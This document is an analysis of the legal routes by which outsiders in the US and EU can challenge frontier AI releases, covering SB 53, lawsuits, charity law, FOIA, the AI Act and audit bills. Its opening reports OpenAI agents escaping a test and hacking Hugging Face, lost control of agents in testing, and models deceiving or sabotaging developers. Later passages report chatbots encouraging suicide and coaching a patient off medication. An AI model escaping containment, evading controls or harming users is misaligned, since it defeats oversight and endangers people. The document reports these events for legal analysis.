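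In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Politico reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This may be because most categories in the law's definition of a critical safety incident require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

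SB 53 lets employees who work on serious safety risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Outsiders have no equivalent right, but they might try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which often allows private plaintiffs to sue over breaches of other statutes. SB 53 expressly allows only the attorney general to seek its penalties, but it does not mention private injunctions. A judge could still decide that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state, and the plaintiff would in any case need to have lost money or property.

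A watchdog called the Midas Project reported OpenAI to the attorney general for allegedly breaking SB 53. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's published framework as requiring extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work, and concluded that the release broke the law. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

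The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not promise to investigate. Nine months later, no investigation or penalty over the release had been made public.

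No judge or official has publicly ruled on the dispute over OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI may have been right. But the episode is a fair test of what a watchdog can do. The Midas Project found an apparent contradiction in public documents within days and got a national magazine to report it, but it had no power to demand the internal records that might have settled the question, make the attorney general answer it, or appeal if he did nothing.

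### What the attorney general can do

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Like the nonprofits, he used the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but unlike them, he does not have to show that he lost money or suffered a special injury. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough protection. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he describes. He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit unfairly singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

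Bonta also had much better evidence than an outside group could have obtained. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that fifteen states had demanded answers from the company in August.

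No court had ruled on Bonta's claims by mid-November. If he wins, a judge could regulate how OpenAI trains and tests models before release. This would go further than anything an outsider has obtained, but outsiders would depend on Bonta to ask for the right order and to enforce it. He could also settle on terms they disliked.

### Four borrowed laws

Outsiders have had more success getting into court with laws that legislators and judges created for other purposes.

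| Route | Who may sue | What matters in court | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | An injured person or a dead person's family | Whether a defect or carelessness caused the harm | Compensation, and sometimes changes to the product |
| Charity law in California | The attorney general, people he authorises, and those with certain roles or legal interests in the charity | Whether the charity's leaders misused its assets or broke its purpose | Return of assets or changes to how the charity is run |
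| Clean Air Act citizen suit | Anyone whom the pollution affects personally | Whether the operator broke a permit rule or emission limit | Pollution controls, a shutdown, or penalties paid to the government |
| Freedom of Information Act | Anyone who asked an agency for records and did not get them | Whether the agency can justify keeping them secret | Release of the records |

### Suing after the harm

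Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's misuse of the product. Besides compensation, the Raines asked for age checks, parental controls and regular audits by an independent monitor. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed the case among those facing OpenAI and mentioned no verdict.

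An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got further in court. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

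Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The company made this deployment decision without a court order. It was facing several lawsuits, but regulators and politicians were also pressing it, so the change cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone. OpenAI similarly removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026 after families had sued over the model's behaviour, but critics had also complained that the model agreed with users too readily. Both decisions fit Mnookin and Kornhauser's account of private bargaining, but they came after the deaths that led families to sue.

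A plaintiff doesn't have to be a user. Hindustan Times lists a suit by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, and another by the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University. Both plaintiffs claim a specific injury, and a hospital might do the same after an attack. It would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack and that the developer should bear some responsibility for another person's crime.

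Documents that a developer publishes voluntarily can help these plaintiffs. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. They point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for model behavior, which sets a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on medical advice less weight. Their lawyers argue that this proves OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. If the argument succeeds, detailed public rules will give outsiders useful evidence, but developers may respond by making their rules vaguer.

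Some families also want judges to control future access. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, have asked for restrictions on children's use of ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Such an order would directly govern a deployment decision, but only after children had used the product for years. It would also address only the kind of danger that harmed this family, rather than every risk the model poses.

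The number of lawsuits may put more pressure on OpenAI than any one of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes one week of October 2026 in which eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought new cases. Dozens of claims about the same design are harder for the company to withstand than one, especially if a jury accepts the first.

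### OpenAI's charitable promises

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it is subject to charity law in ways that most of its rivals are not. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave it $38 million, sued to undo its move away from its original structure, accusing its leaders of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he would appeal.

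The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A win for Musk could have changed who controlled the company and who profited from it, but he did not ask the court to review the safety of particular models. Few outsiders could bring a similar case, since most have never given money to a frontier developer. Musk also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival.

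Groups without Musk's money or history got further by petitioning officials. In April 2025, more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked Bonta to halt OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). The plan at the time would have left the nonprofit with a stake in the business but no control over it. In May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where the company is incorporated.

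The two attorneys general then used their power over the restructuring to make further demands. *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (MLex, 2025) reports that in September 2025 they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to ensure safe deployment, and that they would enforce this. They let the restructuring go ahead in October on conditions that included a safety and security committee with authority to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

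Of these routes, this one came closest to an outside check on releases. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart had leverage because OpenAI needed to complete the restructuring to raise money. But the committee consists of members of OpenAI's own nonprofit board. The campaign group cannot demand a hearing from it, see its reasons or sue if it approves a dangerous model.

The petitioners are still trying to influence how the state enforces the agreement. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit's leadership is independent enough and whether it is keeping its commitments. California law also lets him authorise a private person, known as a relator, to sue over a charity. A group could ask for that permission, but Bonta could refuse.

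### The turbines behind a data centre

The NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, has a stronger legal position against xAI, Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed at least 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without air-pollution permits. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre across the state line in Memphis. It estimates the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

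The Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, in which private people enforce its rules against a polluter. This solves the main problem the Midas Project faced. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's case, ruling that the regulator's view did not bind her and that the turbines did not count as mobile.

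xAI also argued that the NAACP lacked standing and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they hand the government's enforcement power to private groups. Brown rejected both arguments. She reasoned that citizens sue in their own name to remedy harm to themselves, so they are not exercising the president's power. People who live near a polluting power plant are much like the neighbour of Scalia's dam. If higher courts agree with Brown, Congress could write a citizen suit for AI safety without breaking this part of the Constitution, but plaintiffs would still need a concrete injury from the model.

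The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked Brown to end the case because the American military uses xAI's models, including in its operations in Iran. Brown denied the request on 19 October and wrote that she did not consider the national-security concerns "relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, the NAACP's lawyers accused the department of claiming a veto over citizen suits. An outsider with a right to contest releases might face similar opposition, particularly over a model the military wanted.

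As of mid-November, Brown had apparently not decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continues. The October ruling left that request open, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. If she stops them, xAI may have less power for its computers, and its next model may arrive later. But the NAACP has to prove a permit violation, and the model's capabilities are irrelevant to that question. xAI could get the permits, or buy electricity elsewhere, and release the same model.

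### Asking for the government's records

A records request requires the least personal connection. In August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal agencies for documents on the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The administration had described the framework only in general terms, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued on the group's behalf that the government was effectively choosing which companies could release products. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to enforce its request. It did not need to live near a particular site or fear a particular model, because the Freedom of Information Act gives everyone the right to request records. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court treated disclosure laws as a special case, so the rights they create may be easier to enforce in federal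 court than other rights Congress gives the public at large.

The group asked the judge to make the agencies hand over what they could by the end of September. On 30 October the agencies withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, and claimed that all were exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Their reasons included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of the president's communications.

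The lawsuit still produced some information, because the agencies had to list what they were withholding. The list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May. The other 28 records, mostly emails, identify "trusted partners" whom the government had cleared to use a model before its release. Outsiders now know that the framework exists in writing and that officials and AI companies discussed who would get early access. They do not know what it requires, which companies take part or what happens to a model that does badly.

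A judge can examine the records privately and order the agencies to release anything they have no good reason to withhold. The national-security exemption, for example, covers only properly classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes a White House spokesperson who had earlier told reporters that the government would not necessarily share even unclassified material. That political position does not create a legal exemption, though other exemptions can protect some unclassified records. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the claims in early November.

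The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies. Protect Democracy could use it to obtain a test result that OpenAI had given the government, unless an exemption applied, but not one that OpenAI had kept to itself. To get those records, outsiders need a law that requires developers to disclose them. xAI is already fighting one such law, on training data, in a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Even a complete win for Protect Democracy would not change the release decisions, but it might show the public what the government checks and give someone else evidence for a different lawsuit.

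## What can outsiders demand under European law?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to make a frontier developer restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. The power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended through the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Outsiders can urge the Commission to use this power but cannot force it to. Europeans who want stronger rights have to rely on consumer, privacy or product-liability law, or on a right of access to social media data that researchers have already tested in court.

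### Models and the systems built on them

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model itself, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, while an AI system is a product that runs on a model, such as ChatGPT. Chapter V covers models and requires developers of the most capable ones to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could include help with large cyberattacks. The campaign group that fears a new model will help people attack hospitals would therefore want to enforce Chapter V, but most of the Act's rights for outsiders concern systems.

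Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI products, if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants don't have to show a special interest, so they avoid the standing problems that arise in American federal courts. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or set a deadline for one. National authorities have no power over models. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V through its AI Office.

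The Omnibus narrowed this gap slightly. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, even if different companies in the same corporate group built the two (European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). It may act on an Article 85 complaint about such a system, including ChatGPT. But the complaint would have to concern a rule for systems, such as the ban on certain manipulative practices, and the detailed rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The group's fear about what the model can do falls under Chapter V, and Article 85 does not clearly make anyone responsible for receiving a complaint about that. The group could still write to the AI Office, which can investigate on its own initiative.

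Article 86 helps people after a system has affected them personally. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the bank, not the company that trained the model. Article 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define these high-risk systems do not apply until then.

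Article 89 gives a right to complain about a model's developer, but only to "downstream providers", the companies that build systems on someone else's model. They must identify the provision they think the developer broke and explain why. A hospital that had built its own software on the model could probably complain, since the Act's definition of a provider covers organisations that develop systems for their own use. Fear that someone else would use the model to attack it would not be enough. Downstream providers may also be reluctant to report a developer, because they depend on it for access and prices.

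Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or is capable enough to come under the stricter duties. It can first ask the Commission to get information from the developer. The campaign group could send its test results to the panel, but the panel does not have to read them, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

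| Article | Who can use it | Does it reach the model's developer? | What it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85, complaint | Anyone | For the developer's own products, but not clearly for the model's risks | A regulator must take the complaint into account |
| 86, explanation | A person affected by a high-risk system's decision | No | An explanation from the organisation that used the system |
| 89, complaint | Companies that build on the model | Yes | No guaranteed reply or investigation |
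| 90, alert | The scientific panel | Yes | No guaranteed investigation |
| 91–93, enforcement | The Commission | Yes | Documents, access to the model, or limits on its release |

Article 91 lets the Commission itself demand a developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Article 93 lets it request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A developer that deliberately or carelessly ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

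None of this requires developers to get approval before a release. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that a complaint filed a week before release came too early. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act also gives developers far more procedural rights than it gives their critics. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and offer a hearing. It doesn't have to do either for complainants. The Act gives complainants a stronger role in cases against the EU's own institutions. When the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU body for misusing AI, it must involve any complainants closely in the proceedings.

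### When the Commission does nothing

A complainant who hears nothing from the Commission can go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman can embarrass the Commission but cannot overrule it. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman reprimanded the Commission in 2025 over the length and secrecy of proceedings under another digital law.

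Suing the Commission is much harder. Under the EU treaties, a complainant must first formally call on it to act. If it does not state its position within two months, she has another two months to bring a case for failure to act. A letter saying the Commission will not investigate usually counts as a position and ends that case. She must also show that the act she wanted would have been addressed to her or would have concerned her directly and individually. An order to withdraw a model would be addressed to its developer, so she would have to show direct and individual concern.

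The EU's Court of Justice set the test for individual concern in *Plaumann* (1963), where a German clementine importer challenged a Commission decision that kept import duty high. The Court refused to hear the case because anyone could start importing clementines, so the decision did not single the importer out. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court applied the same test to families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who said the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect their homes and livelihoods. The families lost because climate change affects everyone in some way. A hospital worried about an AI model would be in much the same position. It might have a better chance under American rules, which at least don't require an injury that nobody else shares.

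Even with this test, a company with a legitimate interest can complain to the Commission about a breach of competition law. If the Commission rejects the complaint, it must give reasons, and the company can challenge the rejection in court. The AI Act gives no such right to people who complain about a model.

The Act lets national regulators demand more than the public can. A regulator with good reason to suspect a breach by a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. The campaign group might therefore do better to persuade a sympathetic national regulator than to write to the Office itself. The route is weaker for models. National regulators may ask the Commission to use its powers where that would help with their own work, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

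Environmental groups can get around *Plaumann*. Under the Aarhus Regulation of 2006, a nonprofit that has worked on environmental protection for more than two years can ask an EU institution to review its own decision, or its failure to take one, for a breach of environmental law. The institution normally has 16 weeks to reply with reasons, and the group can challenge the reply in the EU courts because it is addressed to the group. Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to make a request together if there are 4,000 of them from at least five member states.

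This right can still leave the original decision in place. The legal charity ClientEarth asked the European Investment Bank to review its approval of finance for a biomass power plant in Spain, and the bank refused to consider the request. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the refusal was wrong, which obliged the bank to deal with the request but did not cancel the finance. An equivalent rule for AI would give the campaign group a reasoned answer by a fixed date, which a judge could check. But a developer could release several models in those 16 weeks, so the right would work better for challenging the Commission's general approach than for stopping one release.

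### Consumer groups and privacy complaints

The AI Act has few remedies of its own, partly because its drafters thought other laws already provided effective ones, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* records. The most promising of these laws is probably the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which lets approved organisations, usually consumer associations, sue a company on behalf of consumers. They can sue only over breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 27 July 2026. An organisation seeking an injunction does not have to prove that anyone has suffered a loss or that the company was careless, and it can ask for a provisional order before the full trial.

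In principle, this gives outsiders a way to stop a breach of the AI Act without waiting for the Commission. Nobody knows yet whether it works for Chapter V. A developer would argue that the Commission's exclusive power to enforce that chapter leaves nothing for a national judge to decide. The consumer association would reply that the EU put the whole Act on the list, with no exception for Chapter V. The breach must also harm consumers' collective interests, which is easier to show for a chatbot's users than for patients in a hospital that a stranger attacks. The campaign group would need either government approval to bring such a case itself or an approved association willing to bring it.

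Individuals can demand more under privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who thinks a company has misused her personal data can complain to a regulator, and can sue that regulator if it doesn't update her on the complaint within three months. She can also ask a nonprofit to act for her, the best known being noyb, a Vienna group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. In 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had invented a story in which a real man murdered two of his children, and asked the regulator to order that the model be corrected.

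Privacy complaints have coincided with changes in deployment. In June 2024 noyb filed complaints in 11 countries against Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. About a week later, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator. The two were already discussing the plan, so noyb's complaints were not solely responsible for the pause. Meta did not start the training until May 2025. A German consumer association then asked a court in Cologne to stop it and lost. Italy's regulator had gone further on its own initiative in 2023, when its order led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks, until the company added privacy information and age checks.

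These powers apply only when personal data is misused. A model that can help attackers break into a hospital might still handle Europeans' data lawfully. A group could look for an unrelated privacy breach and use it to delay the release, much as the NAACP's case about air-pollution permits might slow xAI. But the developer could fix the breach without making the model safer.

### Getting evidence after an injury

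The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives injured people a way to get a developer's internal records, which the Midas Project lacked in California. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

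A claimant must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption by proving otherwise.

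A patient injured when attackers used the model to help shut down her hospital's computers could ask for the developer's tests of how well the model helps with such attacks. The attackers' part in her injury would not reduce the developer's liability, as long as a defect in the model also caused the injury. Proving that would be difficult, because a model that answers questions about computer security is not obviously defective. The hospital could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. These rights arise only after the harm, but a developer that expects to hand over its test records has a reason to take alarming results seriously before a release, and also a reason not to write them down.

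### Researchers against X

The best evidence on what makes an access right work in Europe comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 40 gives a right to data from the largest platforms to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, protect personal data, and need the data to study "systemic risks" such as election interference. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes two routes. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers publicly visible data, such as public posts and their likes. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which researchers apply for through a national regulator, and became fully available only in October 2025.

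Researchers need automated access to study public posts by the million. The European Commission found that the platform X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). Marsh and Seiling add that the access X offered was no better than what anyone could buy from it for $5,000 a month.

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, wanted to examine how posts on X might influence Germany's February 2025 election, but X refused to give it the data. DRI and a German legal charity, the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), sued on 4 February, and a Berlin court ordered X to provide access less than 72 hours later, as Euronews (2025) reported. X objected. After a hearing in May, almost three months after the election, the court lifted its order, and X never had to hand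 over the data. The court accepted that DRI could rely on Article 40 but found that the case was not urgent enough, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. German judges expect requests for emergency orders within a month or two, and the court thought DRI had waited too long.

DRI tried again before Hungary's election in April 2026, and this time it set X strict deadlines. It applied for data on 5 November 2025 and went to court on 17 December, five days after X refused. A different judge at the same Berlin court dismissed the case within a week, ruling that DRI should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters. On 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) reversed this and ordered X to provide the data without quotas until the end of June.

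The single judge who decided the appeal held that Article 40 gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce in court without waiting for the Commission. The judge also held that DRI could sue X in Berlin because the loss to its research would occur there. X had called DRI an activist organisation with political objectives, but the judge found that an organisation could have political aims and still count as a researcher. The judge also accepted that an ordinary lawsuit would have ended too late for research on the election, making the right worthless.

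Article 40 was worded the same in both cases, so the different outcomes came from how DRI used it and which judges heard the cases. DRI had learned from losing the first time, as Galanter's repeat players do, and had the support of GFF and a commercial law firm. A researcher working alone might have given up when X told her to sue in Ireland, where lawyers are expensive and the loser risks a large bill. Even DRI waited 104 days from its application to the order. GFF's lawyer told Reuters that the ruling could not be appealed and that X would face penalty payments if it disobeyed, according to Cyprus Mail's *German court orders X to share data on Hungary's election content* (2026). But other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and X can still contest the claim in a full trial.

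DRI wanted copies of information that X already showed to the public, so the court could order access without exposing X's secrets. An AI developer asked for unpublished test results would have stronger objections than X did.

### What the Commission's fine added

DRI was suing on its own behalf, while the Commission was trying to change how X treated all researchers. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Poor access for researchers was one of three breaches, along with the misleading sale of "verified" badges and an inadequate archive of advertisements (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

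X's first proposed remedies were inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised plan in July 2026. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes X's promises to state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically, to process applications faster, and to provide free access in generous volumes. Samuel warned that X might have made these promises mainly to avoid daily penalties. A tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms had recorded no case of X granting direct access. X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), until January 2027, when the right will have existed for more than three years.

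Alaphilippe found that the Commission's decision relied on several packages of evidence from civil-society organisations. But those organisations had no right to read the decision. When his group, EU DisinfoLab, asked for it, the Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of companies under investigation. The public saw it only because Republicans on a US House committee obtained a copy and published it in January 2026 as supposed proof of European censorship.

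American politicians have also put pressure on the researchers. The same committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, including people associated with DRI, and the US government has sanctioned some people and organisations involved in enforcing the Digital Services Act, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues. It has also joined Musk's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Most frontier developers are American, so Europeans who enforced a similar right against them could expect the same treatment.

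Article 40 might eventually apply to some of those developers directly. The Omnibus allows for the possibility that an AI system itself qualifies as a very large online platform or search engine. Users' conversations with it would mostly be private, so researchers would have to request access through a national regulator, which is slower. They might learn how often people had asked a chatbot for help attacking hospitals, but only once it was in use.

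## Who gains rights under the new American audit laws and bills?

American legislators have mostly given the right to inspect frontier developers to professional auditors. Illinois lawmakers have voted for yearly audits, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put government-licensed verifiers inside the largest companies. These auditors would see much more than the German researchers who sued X asked to see. The public would get an edited version of their findings and have almost no way to dispute it.

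### The audits that California and New York left out

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year from 2030, but legislators cut the requirement that September, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, would also have required yearly audits, but legislators removed them before passing the bill in June 2025. SB 53 still requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

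According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to check their claims. Without audits, those bodies mostly have to work from documents the companies wrote. Outsiders have to work from redacted versions of the same documents.

Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which passed the legislature in May 2026 and requires them every year from 2028. The auditor can see records that a company would otherwise keep private, but residents learn only what the company or the state publishes afterwards. They would need a separate legal right to sue over a careless or missed audit. A yearly audit may also come months after the release that worried them.

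Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, set rules for auditors without requiring developers to hire one. The 2025 text of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. A campaign group that feared a new model would help people attack hospitals could have complained about a dishonest auditor, but not about the model. The first version of SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. It gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits from people injured by their AI, so certification would have strengthened developers' position against outsiders.

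Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 is an even weaker source of rights. A governor's order directs state agencies. It cannot by itself require a private company to accept an audit or give residents the right to sue a company. California's executive orders usually end with a statement that they create no enforceable rights.

### A promise at the White House

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company would not break any law by abandoning the accord, whether it ignored its auditors or stopped hiring them.

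The promise might still have some legal value. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public about what they do, and California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading people about its safeguards. An official could bring a similar case against a company that advertised outside audits and then dropped them without telling the public, which gives companies a reason to describe their audits vaguely.

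Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. That is a reason to bring in specialists, but a legislature would still have to decide whom they should answer to.

### Two kinds of inspection

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. Larger companies would face more outside checks.

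| Company | Size over the previous three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

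The yearly auditor would check whether the company followed its own published safety framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. This would partly fix SB 53's reliance on standards that companies write for themselves.

A company would meet the verifier's standard if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass poisoning. Engineers can estimate some of the numbers, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear for those benefits. The bill gives the people at risk no part in that decision.

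The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk somewhat more broadly than California does. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are the same, but the Act adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of causes, without defining the term. A cyberattack on a hospital could therefore count even if humans directed it, as long as enough patients died or were injured and the model's help was not publicly available.

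A very large developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company could impose reasonable confidentiality rules, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on access in its report. The verifier would report at least every six months to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to do about any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report again within a week.

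These duties also apply to models that a company uses only internally, but they don't let the verifier block a release. A company could launch a model after one report and replace it before the next.

The system would also take time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write rules for verifiers. Once it licensed a verifier with room for a client, very large developers could wait up to a year before being assessed. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027, and the department had taken the full 180 days and then licensed such a verifier immediately, compulsory assessments could have started as late as July 2028.

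### When a verifier finds a danger

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use, which is the strongest power over a deployment decision in any of these American laws and bills. A company that disobeyed would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

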